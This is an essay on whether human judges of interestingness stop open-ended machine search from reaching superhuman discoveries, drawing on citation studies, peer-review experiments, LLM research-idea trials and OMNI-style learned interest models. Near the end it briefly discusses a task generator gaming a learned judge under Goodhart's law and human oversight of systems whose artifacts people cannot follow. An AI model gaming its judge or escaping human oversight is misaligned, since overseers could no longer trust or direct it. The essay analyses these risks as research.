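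The scores have no natural break between ordinary papers and neglected ones, and very high scores are more common than simple models predict. One paper in the physics journals scored 1,722, but when the team reshuffled the citations at random, keeping only their order in time, no paper scored above 30. The highest score overall, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 chemistry paper by Herbert Freundlich on how substances in solution stick to surfaces. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002.

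However, a low citation count does not show that experts rejected or neglected a paper. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper, which argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete, is 14th on the list, but Niels Bohr replied to it within months and physicists argued about it for decades. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points is sixth, but it was the origin of a statistical method that many people used without citing him.

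Other papers were of little use until a later development. Citations of the second paper on the list, a 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide, rose sharply in 2007. By then physicists had isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that chemists can make from graphite oxide. Chemists in 1958 did not misjudge the recipe, because its later importance depended on a discovery that nobody had made yet.

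The people who eventually found a use for such papers often worked in another field. Ke and colleagues report that for about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Journals and libraries had kept these papers whether or not anyone in the original field still wanted them, but a search that relies on a small panel of specialists to decide what to keep could discard work that other fields would later use.

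### Rejections that nobody reversed

Someone eventually recognized the value of the rejected idea in all these cases, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. If de Vries and the others had not repeated the crosses, or had not looked up earlier work, nobody would now count Mendel as a neglected genius. An idea that experts wrongly rejected and nobody revived looks the same as one they rightly rejected.

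Historians therefore cannot count the correct ideas that people failed to recognise. They also cannot show that scientists always accept correct ideas eventually, because the cases in which scientists did not are missing from the record. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, a 2015 study, reports that the chance of revival falls rapidly the longer a paper has gone almost uncited. The papers that remain may be mostly poor, or people may stop looking at old ones, and citation counts cannot show which explanation is right.

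The record is also unrepresentative of machine discoveries. Avery, Mendel and Wegener understood their own ideas and could explain and defend them from the beginning, but there might be no person who can do this for a machine's idea.

### What three medical journals turned away

A study that follows every submission, accepted or rejected, avoids part of this problem. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) tracked 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014), the journals were *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*, and they accepted just 62. Most of the rejected manuscripts later appeared in other journals, so the researchers could compare how often other scientists cited them.

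The editors and reviewers generally judged well. Manuscripts that reviewers scored lower later received fewer citations, and those that editors rejected without review received fewer than those sent to reviewers. But the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

This result is weaker evidence against the editors than it looks. The comparison covered 808 published papers. If the journals had chosen their 62 at random, each of the top 14 would have had about a 92% chance of being rejected, and all 14 would have been rejected about one time in three (0.923¹⁴ ≈ 0.33). So the result does not show that editors are biased against the best work. But it also gives no sign that they could recognize it, even though publication in a famous journal brings citations, which should have helped the 62 rank higher. Some of the rejected papers may have suited a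 specialist journal better.

Records from other journals also show that selection works on average. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compares rejected papers with others in the journals that eventually published them, which largely removes the effect of a journal's fame. The rejected papers received 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in their new journal. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports that manuscripts that editors rejected at the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* and other journals published averaged about 14 citations, compared with 34 for the papers the journal accepted.

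These studies cannot identify valuable papers that were never published or that nobody yet appreciates. Citations measure what other scientists found useful, so if a whole field undervalues an idea, a rejected paper about it will get few citations even if it is later published, and the editors' decision will look correct.

### Do reviewers mark down novelty?

Experts might overlook the best work because they dislike new ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Looking across and looking beyond the knowledge frontier*. At a leading research university, 142 researchers each scored 15 of 150 short grant proposals in medicine, assigned at random so that reviewers could not choose the work they liked. The team measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of medical keywords had never appeared together in earlier papers.

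In one study, reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. The second result is surprising because, if people undervalued whatever they did not understand, specialists should have given higher scores than outsiders. Specialists may see flaws that others miss, or they may hold work in their own field to an unreasonable standard. The study did not compare the scores with how the research turned out, so it cannot show whether the specialists or the outsiders were right.

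Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, found no such penalty at journals. They studied 20,538 manuscripts submitted to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* between 2013 and 2018 and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals in 2018. A manuscript counted as novel if its reference list combined journals that are rarely cited together. Editors were 6.5 percentage points more likely to accept manuscripts in the most novel fifth than those in the least novel fifth. They also favoured manuscripts whose references were otherwise conventional, by 16.3 points. New combinations did best when they appeared alongside familiar literature, roughly as one would expect from Stent's account.

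The two results need not conflict. Scientists might not submit their strangest work to *Cell*, and an unusual reference list is a different kind of novelty from an unusual pair of keywords. Also, a grant reviewer reads a plan, while a journal's reviewer reads a finished study and can see whether the new idea worked.

### Research ideas from a language model

Two experiments at Stanford University directly compare judgements of plans with judgements of finished studies, and half of the ideas came from a machine. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one proposal each for a new way of prompting language models. A system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. For each topic, it generated 4,000 short ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct, and then ranked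 them. A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style so that the prose would not reveal which were the machine's, and 79 experts scored them blind.

The experts rated the machine's ideas as more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84 for the human ones. The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best, since 37 of the 49 thought of theirs on the spot. The reviewers also agreed little with one another. When the team used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarter of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same measure gives 71.9% for finished papers on language models at a major conference.

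In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from the first study. The machine had produced 24 of these ideas and people had produced 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the results, again without knowing whose idea each one was.

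| Average score out of 10 | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The machine's ideas lost points on every measure, significantly more than the human ideas did. They ended up scoring lower than the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

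Part of the fall is probably regression to the mean. In the first round, the 24 machine ideas that people carried out had scored 6.00 for effectiveness, against about 5.5 for all the machine's ideas. The 19 human ideas had scored 4.83, against 5.10 for the full set. When scores are this noisy, groups that scored high or low by chance tend to move back toward the average in a second round. But even if all of that early difference was luck, it would explain less than half of the gap on each of the four measures.

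The reviewers' comments suggest what caused the rest. In the first round, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and scored the idea on that basis. One wrote that a machine's proposal would be a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. In the second round, they could see the results, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that hardly anyone had mentioned before. Some machine ideas had impressed reviewers because they included ratings by native speakers or experts, but the people carrying them out used automatic scoring instead to save money. This happened to only six ideas, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

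The reviewers overrated ideas that looked original on paper. This was the opposite of the mistake that the objection predicts, which is overlooking good ideas because a machine's thinking is foreign. Among the machine's ideas, higher excitement scores in the first round went with somewhat lower excitement scores in the second. These were small projects on prompting that any specialist could follow, so they provide little evidence about ideas beyond human understanding. They do show how poorly experts can predict whether an idea is worth building on, even when they understand it.

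Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024, and newer models may well produce better ideas, but nobody appears to have repeated the execution study with one. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) uses the original results without adding new trials, and *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares the overall mix of ideas from language models with the mix in published papers. It also cites evidence that reviews written by language models focus on technical validity and give novelty less attention than experts do. In 2024, Si and colleagues found that their best automatic judge agreed with the experts' ranking only 53.3% of the time, so letting a model of that generation choose the ideas would not have helped.

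### The price of accepting more

Michael Polanyi defended scientists' resistance to evidence against accepted views, even though they had rejected a correct theory of his own. Between 1914 and 1916 he published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, with strong experimental evidence. Leading scientists thought it ridiculous because it clashed with the new electrical theory of matter, and others rediscovered it only in the 1950s. Stent quotes Polanyi as saying that this "could not have been avoided". Polanyi thought scientists must presume that evidence against the accepted view is invalid, in the hope that it will eventually turn out to be false or irrelevant.

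His reason is that most such evidence is false. Stent gives two examples of claims he considered premature in 1972. Some psychologists claimed that an animal could acquire a memory from an injection of tissue extract from a trained animal. Others claimed to have evidence of extrasensory perception. Nobody could connect either claim with accepted knowledge, and few neurophysiologists bothered to check the memory experiments, which proved hard to repeat. Both claims meet Stent's criterion as well as Avery's discovery does, so the criterion can explain why scientists ignore an idea, but they cannot use it to judge whether the idea is true. Stent even suggested that the scientific community was right to ignore premature claims, according to UC Press' *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*.

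Judging unorthodox ideas more leniently can save a few right ones but let in many more wrong ones. Suppose scientists propose 1,010 unorthodox ideas, of which 10 are right. A strict judge who accepts half of the right ideas and 2% of the wrong ones would accept 5 right ideas and 20 wrong ones. A lenient judge who accepts 90% of the right ideas and 20% of the wrong ones would accept 9 right ideas and 200 wrong ones.

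| | Right ideas accepted | Wrong ideas accepted | Share of accepted ideas that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 5 of 10 | 20 of 1,000 | 20% |
| Lenient judge | 9 of 10 | 200 of 1,000 | 4% |

The strict judge misses five right ideas, and a historian could one day write a moving book about them. The lenient judge misses only one, but accepts 180 more wrong ideas in order to gain four right ones. If V is the value of pursuing a right idea and c the cost of pursuing a wrong one, the lenient judge does better only when

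4V > 180c, or V > 45c.

Whether that holds depends mostly on how much effort it takes to find out that an idea is wrong. If testing each idea takes 103 hours of an expert's time, as in the Stanford experiment, the extra 180 ideas would take about 18,500 hours, or nine years of full-time work. Picbreeder's visitors could keep almost anything they liked, because an unpromising picture took up only a little storage. A mathematician with a formal proof can have a computer check it for mistakes. Wegener's colleagues had no such easy test and had to wait for surveys of the ocean floor.

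## Does human judgement stop open-ended search where it becomes superhuman?

Wegener's colleagues had to judge his theory without a decisive test. In the six cases that involve machines, people nearly always had such a test and usually recognised the discovery much sooner.

| Case | External test | Had people already posed the question? | Time to recognition | Understood later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
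| AlphaGo's move 37 | Result of the game | Yes | Hours | Largely |
| AlphaZero's chess ideas | The program's record of wins | Yes | Within a lesson | In part |
| Strategy in the 2026 points game | Score | Yes | Minutes | By some players |
| Machine-designed devices | Measurement or simulation | Yes | On testing | In part |
| Computer proofs, 1976–2016 | Independent programs, later proof assistants | Yes | Up to 17 years | The Robbins proof well, the others in part |
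| AI proofs of autumn 2026 | Lean, for some of them | Yes | Days | Hardly, so far |
| Scientific ideas that experts rejected | Weak or unused at first | In part | 8 to about 50 years | Yes |

The times do not all measure the same thing. Mathematicians knew at once that a proof of Kepler's conjecture would matter, but they took 17 years to become certain that this proof was correct.

The discoveries that people recognised quickly were answers to old questions, and people could check them without understanding them. Understanding a discovery made little difference to how quickly people recognised it. Mathematicians saw the importance of the Navier–Stokes proof within days, though they still hardly understand it. Mendel explained his ideas clearly, but biologists ignored them for 35 years.

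However, a test does not guarantee that people will recognize a discovery's value. Anyone with a garden could have repeated Mendel's crosses, but hardly anyone did. In the 2022 laboratory experiment, players saw each path's score, but the machine's contribution still faded. People also sometimes see value without a test or a question, as Stanley did with the car on Picbreeder and Fan Chung did with Graffiti's conjecture, though both the car and the conjecture consisted of familiar parts.

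None of these machines posed its own question in its own concepts. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) points out that other well-known machine discoveries, such as AlphaTensor's faster ways of multiplying matrices, also depended on targets people had chosen. The cases are therefore good evidence of how people judge a machine's answers, but almost none of how they would judge its questions.

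### The objection step by step

Written out, the objection to human judges has four steps:

1. The search builds only on what its human arbiters find interesting.
2. People find interesting only what they can learn to understand.
3. Superhuman discoveries are beyond people.
4. So the search stops when its products become superhuman.

Hughes and colleagues come close to this argument. They write that a system stays open-ended only while it can "educate" its observers, and they expect people to find superhuman intelligence interesting only as far as they can learn to understand it. But they conclude that any open-ended system worth building should be able to help its human observers understand it, not that the search must stop.

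### Searches that do not wait for people

Picbreeder's search built only on what people found interesting, because a picture had descendants only if a visitor chose it. AlphaGo instead improved by playing against itself. Hughes and colleagues call a judge inside the system a proxy observer, and AlphaGo was its own, because it played against its own style and learned from whatever beat it. People decided only afterwards whether to adopt its moves.

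OpenAI's search for proofs was somewhere in between, since staff directed it but did not have to approve each lemma. In such a search, people judge rarely and mostly judge large results, such as a solved problem, whose worth is easier to see than a lemma's. Between human decisions, the machine can take many steps that no person would find interesting. The objection is strongest where people have to choose at every stage, for example when they decide which line of research to fund next.

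### Interest without full understanding

Hughes and colleagues define interest in terms of what the observer can learn to predict, so it is partly true by definition that people find interesting only what they can learn to understand. But observers can choose what to predict, and whether they can learn from the same papers depends on that choice. A mathematician might never get better at predicting the next line of OpenAI's proofs, but might get much better at predicting which kinds of problem the model can solve.

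People value many things they cannot explain, including AlphaFold's predictions and NASA's bent antenna. But they need to understand something about the artifact, such as its purpose or, for a theorem, what it states.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) offers some evidence of how useful such partial knowledge is. Contributors to Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, single out some theorems by marking them as main results, putting them on lists of important theorems, or calling them by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. Gangloff measured simple features of each theorem in the library, including the length of its statement and proof, the number of layers of earlier results it builds on, and the mix of fields its proof draws on. Gangloff then combined these features in a formula to predict which theorems people had singled out.

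When people had singled out one of two theorems from the same field, the formula ranked that theorem higher 78% of the time for main results and 83% of the time for listed or named theorems. Guessing would give 50%, and the height of the tower alone gave 71 to 73%. For listed and named theorems, much of the information was already in the theorem's statement.

Measuring these features does not require following the argument, so a reader lost in a proof might still spot many of the theorems that experts value. However, Mathlib contains mathematics that people developed, and the features might be useless for mathematics developed without people.

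In Gangloff's results, how often later proofs used a theorem was a poor guide to whether people had singled it out (58 to 63%), and adding this information to the formula did not help. Apparently the theorems mathematicians single out are often not the ones later proofs rely on. This may be harmless, since the most heavily used lemmas in a formal library are often routine facts. But it is a reason not to assume that people's interest picks out the best stepping stones. Picbreeder's ratings were an imperfect guide to them too.

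### Hard to find, easy to learn

Saying that a superhuman discovery is beyond people can mean that they could not make it or that they could not understand it, and the objection depends on confusing the two. The best strategy in the 2026 points game was, for practical purposes, beyond human discovery. But people would fail to find it interesting only if they could not understand it, and they plainly could. Brinkmann and colleagues report that by the last generation, every player in the groups that had started with machines had a chain of teachers leading back to a machine.

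A superhuman result is evidence that people would not have found the artifact themselves. Concluding that the search stops there requires treating the result as evidence that people cannot learn the artifact either. But a machine can outdo people just by trying more possibilities, and what it finds may be simple. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest there is a region of strategies that people would practically never conceive of but could preserve once shown them.

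None of the seven cases shows that an artifact is beyond human understanding. The best candidates are what AlphaFold has learned about proteins, which nobody seems to have tried to teach to people, and the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples. The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that people can understand everything machines find, because the chess and points-game experiments used ideas that their designers had selected or adjusted to be learnable.

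Hughes and colleagues also give a general reason to expect a limit. A superhuman system may have a better memory than people, so it could keep learning from its own artifacts after its human observers had started to forget the earlier ones. Some discoveries are therefore probably beyond human understanding, but they would stop the search only if there were so many that it could not find a way around them.

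### Ten stepping stones

Losing some artifacts slows a search but doesn't necessarily stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that a discovery needs ten stepping stones and that a human judge independently keeps each one with probability 0.8. All ten survive with probability 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, so the judge loses nearly nine in ten such discoveries.

Suppose a second, equally good judge looks at whatever the first one rejects. If their mistakes are independent, both reject a given stone with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so it survives with probability 0.96. If they make the same mistakes, the second judge rejects everything the first one did, and the probability of survival stays at 0.8.

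| Judges (illustrative numbers) | Chance that one stone survives | Chance that all ten survive |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.80 | 11% |
| Two judges, same blind spot | 0.80 | 11% |
| Two judges, the second also rejecting 60% of the first one's rejects | 0.88 | 28% |
| Two judges, independent mistakes | 0.96 | 66% |

These figures assume that only one route leads to the discovery. If there were five separate routes of ten stones each, a single judge would keep at least one whole route 43% of the time. But people may find the later stones stranger than the earlier ones. A judge who keeps each of the first five stones with probability 0.95 and each of the last five with probability 0.5 would keep a whole route only 2.4% of the time.

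The chance of reaching a discovery falls to zero only if the discovery requires a stepping stone that every judge rejects and no test shows to be worth keeping. Nobody has shown whether such stepping stones exist.

The evidence is mixed on whether real judges make independent mistakes. In the Stanford study of research ideas, two halves of the same pool of reviewers agreed only slightly more often than chance. This makes any single decision unreliable, but it also means that a second panel would often accept ideas the first one rejected.

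Mathematicians' tastes seem more alike. Gangloff fitted one shared formula to the main results, the listed theorems and the named ones, and compared it with a separate formula for each group. For main results, the shared formula ranked 75.8% of pairs correctly and the separate one 78.3%, so the shared formula achieved 25.8/28.3 ≈ 91% of the separate one's improvement over guessing (50%). For the other two groups it achieved 98 to 99%. Individual authors' tastes also differed in stable ways, but these differences were small by comparison. A second mathematician may therefore have much the same blind spots as the first, although the formulas would miss any differences in taste that their features don't capture.

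Second looks also give worthless artifacts another chance to be accepted. If two independent judges each wrongly accept 2% of bad ideas, together they accept nearly 4%. Most unorthodox ideas are bad, so this can add many wrong acceptances.

### Tests and archives

External tests are the best protection where they exist. They can show the value of an artifact that experts dislike, as Go engines did for the early 3-3 invasion. But someone has to decide beforehand what to measure, which is much easier for an old question than for a new one. Tests also tend to come too late to protect stepping stones. In the points game, a test after three moves would have rejected the best strategy.

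If an archive keeps work that was wrongly rejected, people can still recognize its value later. Biologists could go back to Mendel's paper in 1900 because libraries had kept it. Storage is cheap, but someone still has to look at the rejected work again, preferably someone with different knowledge. The citation records suggest that this becomes less likely the longer a paper goes unnoticed.

The archive's contents also matter. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that invents tasks for a simulated robot, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. Its archive stores the tasks the robot has learned and those it has failed, and a language model uses them as starting points for new ones. When the researchers removed the archive, the tasks became significantly less varied.

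But if the language model judges a new task uninteresting, the program discards it before the robot has tried it. The archive protects against losing track of good tasks, but nobody can later correct the model's mistaken rejections because the archive doesn't keep rejected tasks.

### Systems that teach

Another remedy is to improve people's judgement. If teaching raised their chance of keeping each stepping stone from 80% to 90%, they would keep all ten 35% of the time instead of 11%.

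Hughes and colleagues describe two ways to help people understand what an open-ended system has learned. Researchers could study the system from the outside, which currently takes formidable effort for each new subject. They hope to automate some of that work, but a tool that could explain everything an open-ended system produced would have to be able to explain anything at all. Alternatively, developers could build systems that are easier to interpret, or whose goal is to teach their observers.

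The grandmasters' results suggest that teaching can work for at least some ideas. But even with good explanations, people would learn too slowly to keep up with hundreds of manuscripts at a time.

Learners also need a way to check that an explanation is accurate, because a simple but inaccurate one could make them more confident in their judgement without improving it.

### Machine models of human interest

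The remaining option is to let a machine predict what people would find interesting. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) proposed using language models for this, because they have learned from vast amounts of text in which people write about what interests and bores them.

Zhang and colleagues were training software agents to do many different tasks. A common method is to practise the tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, since it is evidently learning something there. But an agent can spend forever learning trivial variations, such as new ways to arrange the cutlery. In OMNI, a language model therefore looks at what the agent can already do and labels other tasks as interesting or boring. Leaving out some adjustments, the program picks a task with a probability proportional to

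|recent success rate − longer-term success rate| × m,

where m is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one. Suppose a boring task has rates of 0.6 and 0.2 and an interesting one has rates of 0.3 and 0.2. Without m, the agent would practise the boring task four times as often. With it, the agent practises the interesting one 250 times as often.

The researchers tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 the agent could not do.

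| How the program chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and predicted interest | 82 | 14 |

The agent even learned more of the boring tasks by mostly skipping them. The language model, a version of GPT-3, did nearly as well as an ideal judge that the researchers built for comparison. But it only had to recognise that collecting seven pieces of wood is much like collecting one, which is far easier than recognising the value of an unfamiliar theorem.

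In *OMNI-EPIC*, a successor to this system, language models also write the code for the robot's tasks and surroundings. Removing the judgement of interest reduced variety there too. With the full system, the robot also learned the most new tasks that a language model rated as interesting, but this is weaker evidence because a language model had also helped to select the tasks. Faldor and colleagues think the approach could generalise well beyond human data as the archive grows, but leave the question to future research.

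Zhang and colleagues expect any such judge to become unreliable once developers train a system to satisfy it. This follows Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A program rewarded for producing tasks the judge likes may learn to produce tasks that nobody else likes. Zhang and colleagues propose correcting the judge with new human ratings as often as necessary. That would probably help, but the people giving the ratings would have the same limits on what they can appreciate.

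Mishra and colleagues found that the best language models predicted how interesting people found school mathematics problems, on average, about as well as other people did. They had 63 people rate the problems and compared their ratings with those of 12 models. The models' average ratings accounted for 48 to 78% of the variation in the human averages. The average ratings from one half of the human group accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's averages.

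The models were worse at reproducing the range of opinion. On a scale from 0 to 100, half of the people's ratings would have to shift by an average of 9.5 points to match the distribution of the other half's. For single models, the figure was 12.4 to 21.9 points. The reasoning models' ratings also followed the problems' difficulty almost entirely, while people's followed it much less. These numbers are rough because the study used only 18 problems, two of them controls. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) also reports that GPT-4o and people partly agreed about images.

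The missing range of opinion matters because one person with unusual taste or knowledge can save a stepping stone, as Chargaff did with Avery's discovery. A machine that reproduces average opinion would have undervalued that discovery, as everyone else did.

A pool of four models came about as close to the range of human ratings as people did to one another, and adding more models tended to make the match worse. Mishra and colleagues think this is because related models give similar judgements. That can't be the whole explanation, since three of the four models in the best small pool belong to the same family, Mistral. Gangloff found that judges from different companies, Qwen and Llama, also agreed closely about theorems. Consulting several language models may therefore add much less independent judgement than it appears to.

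In Gangloff's comparison, the Qwen judge did about as well as the formula based on simple features when it could see the proofs, and did better only on the lists of important theorems. Gangloff attributes this advantage to what the model has learned of the canon, the results that people teach and survey as landmarks. That would not help with a result that resembled nothing in the canon. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may be better judges.

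Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, object to the idea of imitating human interest. A model like OMNI's in effect predicts what a person would want to learn next, but a machine with different knowledge may learn more from something else. They doubt that such a model can tell promising directions from dead ends where people do not yet have intuitions. In their view, a truly open-ended system cannot rely on people to filter its products.

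Herrmann and Schmidhuber would have the machine estimate its own future progress. Let Kʳ(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces the data x within r steps. As r grows, Kʳ(x) can drop, and each drop means the machine has found a pattern that lets it describe the data more briefly. A new artifact is interesting if combining it with the data the machine already has is expected to lead to further drops. They prove that expected future progress shrinks exponentially with the time since the last drop, so a machine can use its recent progress to decide where to continue. They confirmed the trend in three simple models of computation.

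Time here means computing effort, and hardly anyone had worked on Mendel's idea, so the rule does not imply that biologists were right to forget it. The bigger problem is that a machine could make excellent progress on patterns that are no use to anyone.

### A loss or a safeguard

Herrmann and Schmidhuber regard dependence on human judges as a defect, and the example of the ten stepping stones shows how serious it could be. Even when people judge each step fairly well, the search can still lose most of the discoveries that need many steps. Those might include a drug or a material that people could have used without understanding how the machine found it.

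People also have practical reasons to let machines judge for them. Gangloff notes that research systems already produce ideas and lemmas faster than anyone can read them, and that in practice a language model usually decides which ones are interesting. This can happen without anyone choosing it on principle. A mathematician who has 722 new manuscripts and only an afternoon to read will naturally ask a machine which ones to read.

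Hughes and colleagues argue that people must at least partly understand why new artifacts matter to oversee and direct the system that makes them. Without that understanding, the system may be unsafe, and it is no longer open-ended for people. Hughes and colleagues also worry about inventions that can be used for both good and harm, especially when the system can act on them immediately, and about whether institutions will have time to adapt. A search that slowed down when people could no longer follow it would give institutions some of that time.

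But failing to see an artifact's worth is different from seeing its danger. A recipe for a poison can be easy to understand and obviously useful to somebody, while a lemma that nobody can follow may be harmless. Judges who keep whatever they find interesting could discard the lemma and keep the recipe. The limit on human judgement is therefore a poor safeguard by itself, and checking for danger directly would be better. The limit also disappears when a machine model of human interest replaces the human judges, though the choices might still look human for some time.

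Another reason not to regret the limit is that worth may simply mean worth to people. Hughes and colleagues give human observers priority because the aim is to produce artifacts valuable to individuals and society. Gangloff observes that a machine could list true statements endlessly, whereas pure mathematicians want a small framework of ideas from which they can rebuild the rest. If a theorem could never mean anything to anyone or lead to anything else, it is hard to see what people would lose by not having it.

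This does not apply to stepping stones. A lemma that no person could appreciate might lead to a vaccine that everyone would value, and discarding the lemma would then be a loss by people's own standards.

Separating the decision to keep an artifact from the decision to act on it could avoid some of these losses. Machines could store and build on lemmas that no mathematician finds interesting, while people decide which of the eventual results to use. This is fairly safe in pure mathematics, where a stored lemma does nothing by itself. It would be harder in a search that runs experiments in the world, where continuing the search requires acting.
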